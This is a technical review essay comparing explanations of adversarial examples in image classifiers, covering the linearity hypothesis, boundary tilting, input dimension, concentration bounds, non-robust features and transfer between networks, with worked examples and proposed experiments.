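Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded in 2014 that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Near-linear units keep gradients flowing during training, but their linearity also lets an attacker's small changes add up. RBF units, by contrast, respond only near particular points. This keeps their confidence low elsewhere, but they generalise poorly because they cannot recognise an object after any significant transformation.

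Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried several models built from quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, in search of a compromise. Every model with enough curvature to resist the attack had high error on its training images. The researchers hoped that better optimisation methods might eventually make it possible to train models that are more nonlinear and avoid the tradeoff.

This is thin evidence for a fundamental tension. The paper gives no figures for the failed models, and a few failures with the training methods of 2014 cannot show that no such model is trainable. The paper also contains a counterargument. A network with enough hidden units can approximate a function that is flat around each training image and still gives different images different labels, which a linear model cannot do. The difficulty would then lie in the functions that ordinary training finds. Adversarial training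 gave some support to that view, because it made a maxout network much harder to fool with FGSM without replacing any of its piecewise-linear units.

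## The boundary tilting objection and the role of input dimension

The linear explanation relies on the number of inputs, because with enough pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the activation. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) found this argument unconvincing and proposed that adversarial examples arise when a decision boundary tilts so far that it passes close to the data. This can happen to a linear model, but it doesn't have to.

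### The ratio objection

An attacker with max-norm budget ε can raise a linear model's activation by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Tanay and Griffin accept this, but point out that the activation w·x is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as images get larger, the activation also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the change to the activation stays constant. This ratio matters because a change of 30 would outweigh activations that are usually around 5 but have little effect on activations that are usually around 300.

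They tested this on the MNIST 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation, added a little random noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. An SVM places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The second length is greater only because there are more pixels to change. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels gave the attacker no visible advantage.

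Tanay and Griffin also doubt that attacks on linear MNIST models have much in common with the attack that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon. The MNIST perturbations are easy to see, and Tanay and Griffin consider them meaningful because they look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had seen no such relationship. FGSM keeps only the sign of each weight, which makes the resemblance harder to spot, whereas Tanay and Griffin moved along the weight vector itself.

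### A linear model without adversarial examples

Their counterexample uses two artificial classes of 100×100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, including on new images. Its weights were near zero on the left and roughly equal on the right.

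To reach this model's boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, changing 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each. A person would also place the result halfway between the classes. Changing the same pixels by another 0.5 produces an image that belongs to the other class. The model therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs.

This refutes the literal claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. It leaves open the weaker claim that linearity is enough on most realistic tasks, where no block of pixels reveals the class. Tanay and Griffin concede that the problem is very artificial, but they object that the linear explanation offers no way to predict which classes of images will be vulnerable.

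### How a boundary tilts

Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. A good boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but its slope in directions along which the images barely vary has little effect on accuracy.

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first, u, is typically around 1 in size, and its sign gives the class. The second, v, is typically around 0.001. A linear classifier computes the score

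cos θ · u + sin θ · v,

where θ is the tilt of the boundary. At θ = 9° the score is 0.988u + 0.156v, and at 81° it is 0.156u + 0.988v. Even at 81°, v is so small on ordinary data that u nearly always decides the sign. But the weights have length 1, so the score is also the distance to the boundary. An input with u = 1 and v = 0 was 0.988 away from the boundary before the tilt and is 0.156 away after it. The shortest route across now runs mostly along v, a direction in which real data hardly move.

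Tanay and Griffin give a formula for how many labels such a tilt changes. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with independent coordinates whose variances are V along u and V′ along v, then tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the label of a fraction

(1/π) [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)], with r = √(V′/V).

In their example the variances are 1 and 0.000001, so r = 0.001, and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle (9° to 81°, as above). The tangents are 0.158 and 6.31, so the formula gives (0.00631 − 0.00016)/π. About 0.2% of labels change, while the boundary comes more than six times closer. If the variance along v is exactly zero, no labels change.

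Measuring tilt on real data requires a reference boundary. Tanay and Griffin use that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. This boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two averages and crosses it at the midpoint. The deviation angle δ is the angle between this classifier's weight vector and that of the model under study. If the model's boundary also passes through the midpoint, its distance from each class average is half the distance between the averages, multiplied by cos δ. This distance is greatest at δ = 0 and shrinks to zero as δ approaches a right angle.

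Tanay and Griffin use the nearest-centroid classifier as their reference because it is the only linear classifier that can meet their strict criterion for having no adversarial examples. The criterion is that reflecting each class through the boundary produces the other class, as it does for the half-noise images. On most tasks, the nearest-centroid classifier doesn't meet it either.

### Regularisation and the three types

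Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error on average. They then trained one SVM with regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely a model fits its training images, and one without. The regularised SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of about 3% of a right angle. The unregularised SVM fitted every training image, including the pure noise, by using directions that happened to separate the noise images. Its deviation angle was 97% of a right angle. Although this SVM was linear, the perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like static, much like the one that fooled GoogLeNet.

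On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the deviation angle rose from about 5% of a right angle under the strongest of seven levels of regularisation to 92% under the weakest, as the weight vector moved into directions of low variance. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level.

They sort adversarial examples into three types by the classifier they affect:

- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier, for which the phenomenon is weakest.
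- Type 1 affects classifiers with a deviation angle up to that of the most accurate linear classifier. Tilting within this range can buy accuracy.
- Type 2 affects classifiers that tilt further than the most accurate one. Some other classifier is then at least as accurate and harder to fool.

Tanay and Griffin suspect that the adversarial examples of deep networks are type 2, caused by a non-linear form of boundary tilting. If so, better regularisation might remove them without reducing accuracy. They say they don't know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it is possible.

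One of their own results makes the overfitting part of this less convincing. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, test error fell to 1.2%, but the deviation angle rose to 95% of a right angle, higher than for any of the seven earlier classifiers. They describe the resulting adversarial examples as type 2. By their own definition, type 2 requires a less tilted classifier that is at least as accurate. They don't present one, so tilt may sometimes contribute to a classifier's accuracy.

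A second kind of rescaling, which gives every principal component of the data the same variance, produced a classifier with 1.5% error that a perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁸ could fool. That case is an artefact of rounding errors, which had left traces of variance in components that should have had none. The rescaling then amplified those traces. The case still shows that test accuracy is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary.

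### When extra inputs help an attacker

The ratio objection depends on the activation growing like n. The activation is a sum of n terms, and it grows like n if the terms mostly share a sign. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them cancel and the sum typically grows only like √n. The attacker chooses the sign of every change, so the attack's effect on the activation grows like n in both cases, provided the average weight magnitude m is fixed. Relative to the activation, that effect stays constant in the first case and grows like √n in the second.

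Which case applies depends on what the new inputs contain. Suppose each of the n inputs has the same weight m and averages μ above some middle value in one class and μ below it in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation σ. The mean activation for each class is then mμn from the threshold, with a standard deviation of mσ√n. The error rate depends only on the ratio of this distance to the standard deviation, μ√n/σ, and an attacker can change the classification of a typical image once ε exceeds μ.

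Take σ = 0.25 and an error rate of 2.3%, which puts the average image two spreads from the threshold. With 784 inputs, μ must be 2 × 0.25/28, or about 0.018. There are several ways to get from there to 40,000 inputs, the same increase as in Tanay and Griffin's test:

| Added inputs | Activation grows like | Error rate | ε needed at 784 inputs | ε needed at 40,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
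| Copies of the old ones | n | stays at 2.3% | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Independent, each as informative as the old ones | n | falls almost to zero | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Independent, but each less informative, so that the task stays as hard | √n | stays at 2.3% | 0.018 | 0.0025 |

Adding copies of existing inputs does not help the attacker, because the copies repeat both the evidence and the noise. Adding independent inputs helps when each input then carries less evidence for the class. The classifier has to combine weak evidence from many inputs, and the attacker can reverse all of it at once by changing each input by a similarly small amount.

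Interpolating a digit from 28×28 to 200×200 mostly repeats information already in the image, so the result of Tanay and Griffin's test was almost inevitable. The test is a fair answer to the claim that dimension alone makes linear models fragile, but it doesn't show what happens when a higher resolution adds new detail.

### The same enlargement in convolutional networks

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected a different part of the 2014 argument. The average size of the weights shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because engineers normally start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs of each unit. This keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. With d inputs, a typical weight is then of order 1/√d, and the attack's effect grows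 like d × 1/√d = √d. The output stays the same size, so the effect also grows relative to the output. To be equally robust at every image size, a network would need weights of order 1/d, but starting with weights that small would make the signal die out on its way through a deep network.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, to a first-order approximation, vulnerability grows like the square root of the input dimension for a broad class of fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The proof assumes that weights are random with mean zero, that different layers are independent, and that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights. These assumptions describe a network before training and don't cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that many modern networks use.

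To test whether the result holds after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying pixels, then trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size. But the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient, which determines the effect of a small max-norm attack, still grew like √d, and the networks trained on larger images were easier to fool. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the permitted set after each one. It could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so the result concerns very small perturbations.

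Tanay and Griffin had also enlarged images without adding information, and had found no change. Their tilting mechanism could reconcile the two results. Enlarging an image from 32×32 to 256×256 turns each pixel into a block of 64 copies. On ordinary images, the copies in a block all have the same value, so the data have no variance in directions where the copies differ, and only the sum of their weights affects a linear model's output. An attacker, however, can change the copies separately and exploit every difference between their weights.

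An SVM's weights have no such differences for an attack to exploit, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so exact copies of a pixel always get equal weights. A neural network starts with random weights, which do differ within a block. In a linear model, plain gradient descent preserves these differences, because each update is also a weighted sum of training images. At the start of training, the attack on such a model is √64 = 8 times as strong as on the small images, exactly as the √d argument predicts, while the model's output on ordinary images is no larger.

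One observation by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives this explanation some support, though they don't offer it themselves and a convolutional network is more complicated than a linear model. They found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, by a margin that grew like √d. They suggest that networks may return to their pre-training gradient properties away from the training data.

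Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to raise its current loss, weakened vulnerability's dependence on image size. With a large enough budget the dependence disappeared, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The tradeoff between accuracy and vulnerability was essentially the same at all four sizes, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32×32. The extra vulnerability on enlarged images therefore came from how networks are ordinarily built and trained, and is not inherent to all classifiers.

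The researchers then took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256×256 pixels, and compared them with shrunken versions. After ordinary training, vulnerability depended on image size much as before. But adversarial training now gave a much better tradeoff at full resolution than on the shrunken images, so the defender could use the genuine detail.

### The concentration argument

Another line of argument ignores how a classifier works and asks what geometry imposes on all of them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start from a fact about the unit cube, the set of all images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. Take any region that fills at least half of the cube, and add every point within a Euclidean distance ε of it. The part of the cube still left out has a volume of at most

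e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

whatever the shape of the region and however large n is. For ε = 1 this is 0.7%. The diagonal of the cube has length √n, which is 28 for MNIST and 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. In a large cube, then, almost every point is a comparatively tiny step away from any region that fills half of it.

Now pick a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the cube. The region with other labels fills at least half, so all but 0.7% of the cube either has another label already or lies within distance 1 of one. Images of the class are not spread evenly over the cube, so Shafahi and colleagues allow for the highest density U that the class reaches anywhere, where U = 1 means perfectly even. A random image of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with a probability of at least

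1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trace this to a misprint and derive the version above. The result holds for both linear and non-linear classifiers. It is much less informative for the max norm, which the 2014 argument used, because the bound stays the same but a max-norm budget can't sensibly exceed 1, while a Euclidean budget can grow with √n.

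Whether the theorem guarantees anything depends on U. If a class is concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, U is so large that the bound drops below zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Shafahi and colleagues proved that copying each MNIST pixel into a b×b block multiplies the Euclidean budget that defeats every possible classifier by b, which leaves the fundamental limit unchanged per pixel. In their experiments, ordinary networks were far easier to fool on enlarged digits, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute this extra fragility to weak training. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the proof predicts. The perturbations needed to fool them were twice as long at 56×56 as at 28×28, and twice as long again at 112×112.

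Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56×56 MNIST digits, which have 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. That seems right, but CIFAR-10 is also a harder task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of U.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how densely packed real image classes are. For each class they drew the smallest box around at least 30,000 images, with its sides along the principal components, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. The density U is then at least e^(λn). The exponential in the bound shrinks only like e^(−πγn), where γ is the mean squared change per pixel value. Successful attacks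 typically had γ of 0.0001 or less, which makes πγ about 0.0003 at most. A λ of 0.80 is more than two thousand times larger, so the theorem gives no useful bound for these images. The estimates are rough, because most of the 30,000 images were altered copies of a few hundred originals, such as flips and crops, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off.

The measured crowding removes a proof that adversarial examples are inevitable, but it does not prove that a robust classifier is possible, because the classes must also be far enough apart. The same kind of geometry supports a stronger argument when the randomness is in the network rather than in the images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses it to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

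### Real photographs at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran the largest of these tests on images with real detail. They took three collections of high-resolution images (vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to trace to one of ten generators) and shrank the images to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, making 192 networks in total. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

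For the most robust network at each image size, that number fell about 6-fold between 64 and 400 pixels on the food images, and more than 20-fold on the generated images. These are squared changes, so they exaggerate the effect. On the food images, the root-mean-square change fell from 0.018 to 0.0075, or from about 4.5 to about 1.9 grey levels on the 255-step scale.

The √d result predicts that the root-mean-square change should fall by a factor of 400/64 = 6.25. For the three undefended convolutional networks, it fell by factors of 2.8 to 5.3 on the food images and 2.9 to 11.5 on the generated images. Higher resolution made these networks easier to fool, but √d predicted the size of the effect poorly. The wide range on the generated images is consistent with the idea that thinly spread evidence matters. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger where classification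 depends on weak cues, such as the traces a generator leaves.

The adversarially trained networks in this study are a poor test of whether adversarial training can remove the dependence on image size. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. In the usual Euclidean version of PGD, that covers a distance of at most 2, however large the image. Spread evenly, this is 0.018 per value at 64×64 pixels but only 0.003 at 400×400. The networks for large images would then have trained against much smaller changes per value, so it would not be surprising if they resisted only smaller ones.

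Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. They proved that the extra perturbation these attacks need becomes negligible as n grows, provided that every label keeps some fixed share of the cube and that the class densities are bounded. In their experiments the extra perturbation was modest and mostly shrank as resolution increased. The experiments are stronger evidence here than the proof, because their own measurements cast doubt on the assumption that the densities are bounded.

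### Low-variance directions in deep networks

Tanay and Griffin analysed only linear classifiers, so the idea that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting was a guess. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended this idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. Input gradients would then point along directions in which real images vary, which would explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret.

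Measurements by Salvatore and colleagues are broadly consistent with this. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class vary in almost all of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions tended to fall as robustness rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks, which is still far more than for real photographs. Removing the tilt should produce a network that rejects images with strange variation in unused directions. But the link between robustness and dimension is loose. One network classified 43% of test images correctly under attack, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, although its classes still varied in between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions.

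Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the closest point on the boundary, then the closest point in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. For ordinary networks, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to notice.

A flat tilted boundary cannot look like this. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so every direction at right angles to that route runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. With ten classes, a linear classifier has at most nine flat boundaries around an image, so the search would run out after nine directions. Finding 50 means that the boundary curves around the image, and Tanay and Griffin's tilted plane can be at most a local approximation of it. Their more general point has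 better support. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did, and that adversarial training moved the boundary further away.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether dimension matters because of how real images are distributed or because of how networks are built. Increasing dimension by enlarging images probably involves a different mechanism from increasing it by adding real detail, and an experiment would have to separate the two.

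Researchers could test this on enlarged images with little compute by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment, either with starting weights that are equal within each block of copied pixels or with a penalty on weight differences within a block. If leftover random weights cause the √d growth, either change should eliminate it without adversarial training. If the growth persists, the reconciliation proposed above is wrong.

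A different comparison is needed when higher resolution adds real detail. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confines the attacker to a fixed subspace of the input space and varies its dimension. Choosing the subspace by how much real images vary along it would help distinguish boundary tilting from evidence spread thinly over many real details. If tilting is the cause, an attacker confined to high-variance directions should gain little from higher resolution. If the evidence is thinly spread, that attacker should gain almost as much as an unrestricted one. The adversarially trained networks would need the same perturbation budget per pixel at every image size.

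## The view that adversarial examples come from features in the data

In Tanay and Griffin's account, an attacker moves an image in directions that carry little or no information about its class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the attacker instead changes patterns that people can't see but that predict the class, on new images as well as on training images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails, and a small perturbation can reverse the patterns.

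### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this account, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, its usefulness is its correlation with the label,

E[y·f(x)],

where E is the average over the data. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image,

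E[min over permitted η of y·f(x + η)].

A feature is robust if its correlation with the label stays positive under attack. A useful, non-robust feature is clearly positively correlated with the label on ordinary images, but an attack can make that correlation negative.

The earlier example has 784 independent inputs, each averaging 0.018 above or below a middle value depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The sum of the inputs, measured from the middle value, averages +14 or −14 with a standard deviation of 7. Scaled to variance 1, the sum has a usefulness of 14/√(14² + 7²) = 0.89. A max-norm attacker can move the unscaled sum by up to 784ε, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.39 at ε = 0.01 and −0.61 at ε = 0.03. Whether the feature is robust therefore depends on ε. A single pixel that is black in one class and white in the other would keep a robust usefulness of 0.94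 at ε = 0.03.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case where the most accurate classifier relies heavily on a fragile feature. The two classes are normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. If the measurements are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement, u, averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another, v, averages ±0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then 4 and 300. On a typical input from the positive class, u adds 4 to the score and v adds 9. Using u alone gives an error rate of 2.3%, and using both gives about 0.016%. But an attacker who lowers v by 0.05 reduces the score from 13 to −2, which changes the predicted class.

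For small budgets, and for a close approximation to adversarial training, they proved that the trained model learns the correct means but overstates the variances. It replaces a variance s by

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the training budget grows. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weights in the example become about 3.7 and 2.7. The same attack on v now moves the score by only 0.14, and the error rate returns to about 2%. The model has given up its best evidence in exchange for robustness. In the tilting example, by contrast, the low-variance direction told the classifier nothing about the class, so the classifier could have ignored it at almost no cost.

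### Filtering the training images

To test whether the data are responsible, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x, they took these steps:

1. Record the activations that x produces in the last layer before the class scores.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
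3. Change this second image by gradient descent until its activations nearly match those of x.
4. Store the result with the label of x.

The features that the robust network uses should now agree with the label. The other features come from the random starting image and should be unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

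| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered by the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered by an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The budgets are Euclidean. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, ε = 0.5 changes each value by about 2.3 grey levels out of 255.

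A network trained in the ordinary way on the filtered images resisted the weaker attack on nearly half of the test images. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that near-linear units and ordinary training are enough to make a network fragile, since neither had changed. A defender of the linear account could reply that the new data led to smaller input gradients, but the harm linearity does would then depend on the data.

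The new network was still much less robust than the robust network used to filter its training images. In a version of the experiment where the filtered images started from random noise instead of other training images, accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 77.33% on the filtered training images, 62.49% on filtered test images and 48.27% on normal test images. Some of the robustness therefore failed to generalise, and some was lost because filtered images differ from normal ones. The filter also depends on how good the robust network is, and nobody can check directly that it removed the non-robust features and nothing else.

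### Learning from the wrong labels

For their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features should predict the correct class. They perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance so that an ordinary network would assign it to a chosen target class, then gave it the target's label. A picture that was still obviously a cat might now be labeled "deer". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

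In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". This fixed version is the harsher test, because the visible features consistently point to the wrong label. A network that relied on them would call a normal cat a deer and get almost everything wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images in nine groups |
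| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the ImageNet ones because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally large, so random guessing would score 10%. The nine ImageNet groups are uneven, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 underlying classes.

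In the fixed version, the new network was never trained on an image with its original label, yet it classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly. If it had relied on the visible features in its training set, it would have given the next class on the list, but it did so for only 16.2% of the images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal images of the target class. Perturbations that only exploited a quirk of the first network's weights would not have helped the second network classify normal images.

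When the researchers generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network classified only 5.8% of normal images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. The adversarially trained network relies on robust features, and small perturbations can't add many of those from another class, so the new network learned from the visible cats and dogs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the mislabelled-image test on five medical image collections and reached the conclusion in its title.

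Features that help a network on average can also mislead it, even without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images that a robust network classifies correctly but an ordinary one misclassifies, and attributes these errors to non-robust features.

### Leaked clues and contaminated features

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation can also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. The shift is too small to change the feature's sign, but if the labels are random, it creates a small correlation between the feature and the label. Goh estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy on the random-target set.

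Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the fixed-target set to control for this. In that set, the robust features are initially strongly correlated with the wrong class, and a small shift can't reverse the correlation. This is a good answer, and it makes the 43.7% figure for CIFAR-10 stronger evidence than the more striking 63.3%.

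Another objection is that a feature can meet the formal definition of useful and non-robust even when the data contain no fragile clue to the class. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed a feature by adding a useless, fragile component to a useful, robust one. The tilted score 0.156u + 0.988v from the boundary tilting section has the same structure. All its information about the class comes from u, while v makes it easy to attack.

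The fixed-target experiment can distinguish the two cases. If a network's features were contaminated in this way, the attack would change v, but u would still indicate the original class. A new network would then learn to associate u with the wrong label and fail on normal images. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore evidence against boundary tilting as the whole explanation for CIFAR-10, at least where the tilt is along uninformative directions.

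Eric Wallace suggested in the same discussion that the new network might simply be copying the old one through the labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description if it means that the new network learns the old one's features. They argued that such copying would produce good accuracy on normal images only if those features were useful there. That seems right, but it also means the experiment reveals only features some network has already learned, not everything fragile in the data.

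### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and carry almost no useful features. The attack starts from a target network f and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, all with the same architecture but different random starting weights. At each step, it reduces

loss(f, x, target class) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x, correct class).

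The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer. The second keeps the other ten networks' answers correct, which discourages any change that would lead networks in general to predict the target class. The attack fooled f 98.6% of the time with a max-norm budget of 8/255 and 99.3% of the time with a Euclidean budget of 2.5.

Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network that was not used in the attack, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. Nakkiran used ordinary PGD as the comparison.

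| Attack | New network gives the target class | Correct on normal images after training on the examples | Gives the next class instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, max norm | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples hardly transferred to other networks, and a network trained on them learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. Some adversarial examples are therefore "bugs" in one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls such examples adversarial bugs.

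Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, because accurate networks would still learn useful features that an attacker can reverse. They also said the result supported their explanation of transfer, since networks no longer learned useful features from the examples that had stopped transferring.

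Both sides are right about the central point, because a single network can have both weaknesses around the same image, and the method of attack determines which one appears. But Nakkiran's figures weaken the reply's further claim that networks generalise better from non-robust features than from robust ones. They did so in the original experiment, by 43.7% to 16.2%, but with Nakkiran's max-norm PGD examples they generalised better from the robust features, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

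Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile clues. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any max-norm perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, was also robust after one pass through the 10,000 training images. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, perturbations at ε = 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network became fragile while memorising the wrong labels, much as Tanay and Griffin's unregularised classifier did on noise images. Engstrom and colleagues noted that the fragility disappears without the label noise or the overfitting.

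Nakkiran warned, based on the original experiment, that an attacker who can imperceptibly perturb every training image could make the trained network give systematically shifted answers, even with all the labels left correct. The original CIFAR-10 result implies a success rate of 43.7% for this attack, by the symmetry of the labels.

### What networks share when attacks transfer

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues instead attributed transfer to features in the data. They argued that different networks learn many of the same fragile features, so changing one to indicate the wrong class can fool every network that relies on it.

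In both explanations, the shared weakness comes from the data, and both predict the 2013 finding that attacks transfer between networks with no training images in common. They are identical in the 784-input example, because the feature is a weighted sum. They differ when a useful feature isn't linear. One such feature is Tramèr and colleagues' two-pixel pattern, which a quadratic model can use and a linear model can't. In that case, attacks did not transfer between the two models.

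Ilyas and colleagues tested for shared features directly by training five architectures on the fixed-target images made for a ResNet-50. The architectures that then reached higher accuracy on normal test images were also fooled more often by ordinary ResNet-50 attacks, as expected if they learn the same features as ResNet-50. This evidence is weak by itself because it rests on five architectures, and those most similar to ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for other reasons.

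Nakkiran's attack is a problem for a strong version of the linear explanation, in which all the networks compute nearly the same linear function. If they did, an attack that fooled one network would rarely leave the others unaffected, but Nakkiran's did almost every time. The feature explanation accounts for this more easily, because it allows each network to have weaknesses of its own as well as features it shares with the others.

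A more direct test would remove from the attack every direction that the linear classifier uses. Softmax regression on CIFAR-10 has ten weight vectors, and its decisions depend on at most nine directions of the 3,072-dimensional input space. Researchers could attack a deep network with PGD and, after every step, delete the part of the perturbation that lies in those nine directions, which would leave the linear classifier's predictions unchanged. If the features that networks share are the linear classifier's weights, such examples should transfer little better than noise, and a network trained on them with the target labels should learn nothing useful. If the shared features need not be linear, most of the transfer and learning should survive. A control that deletes nine random directions would measure the effect of the restriction itself.

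### Features in superposition

The feature account leaves open how a network represents its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features must overlap. The overlap does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely appear together.

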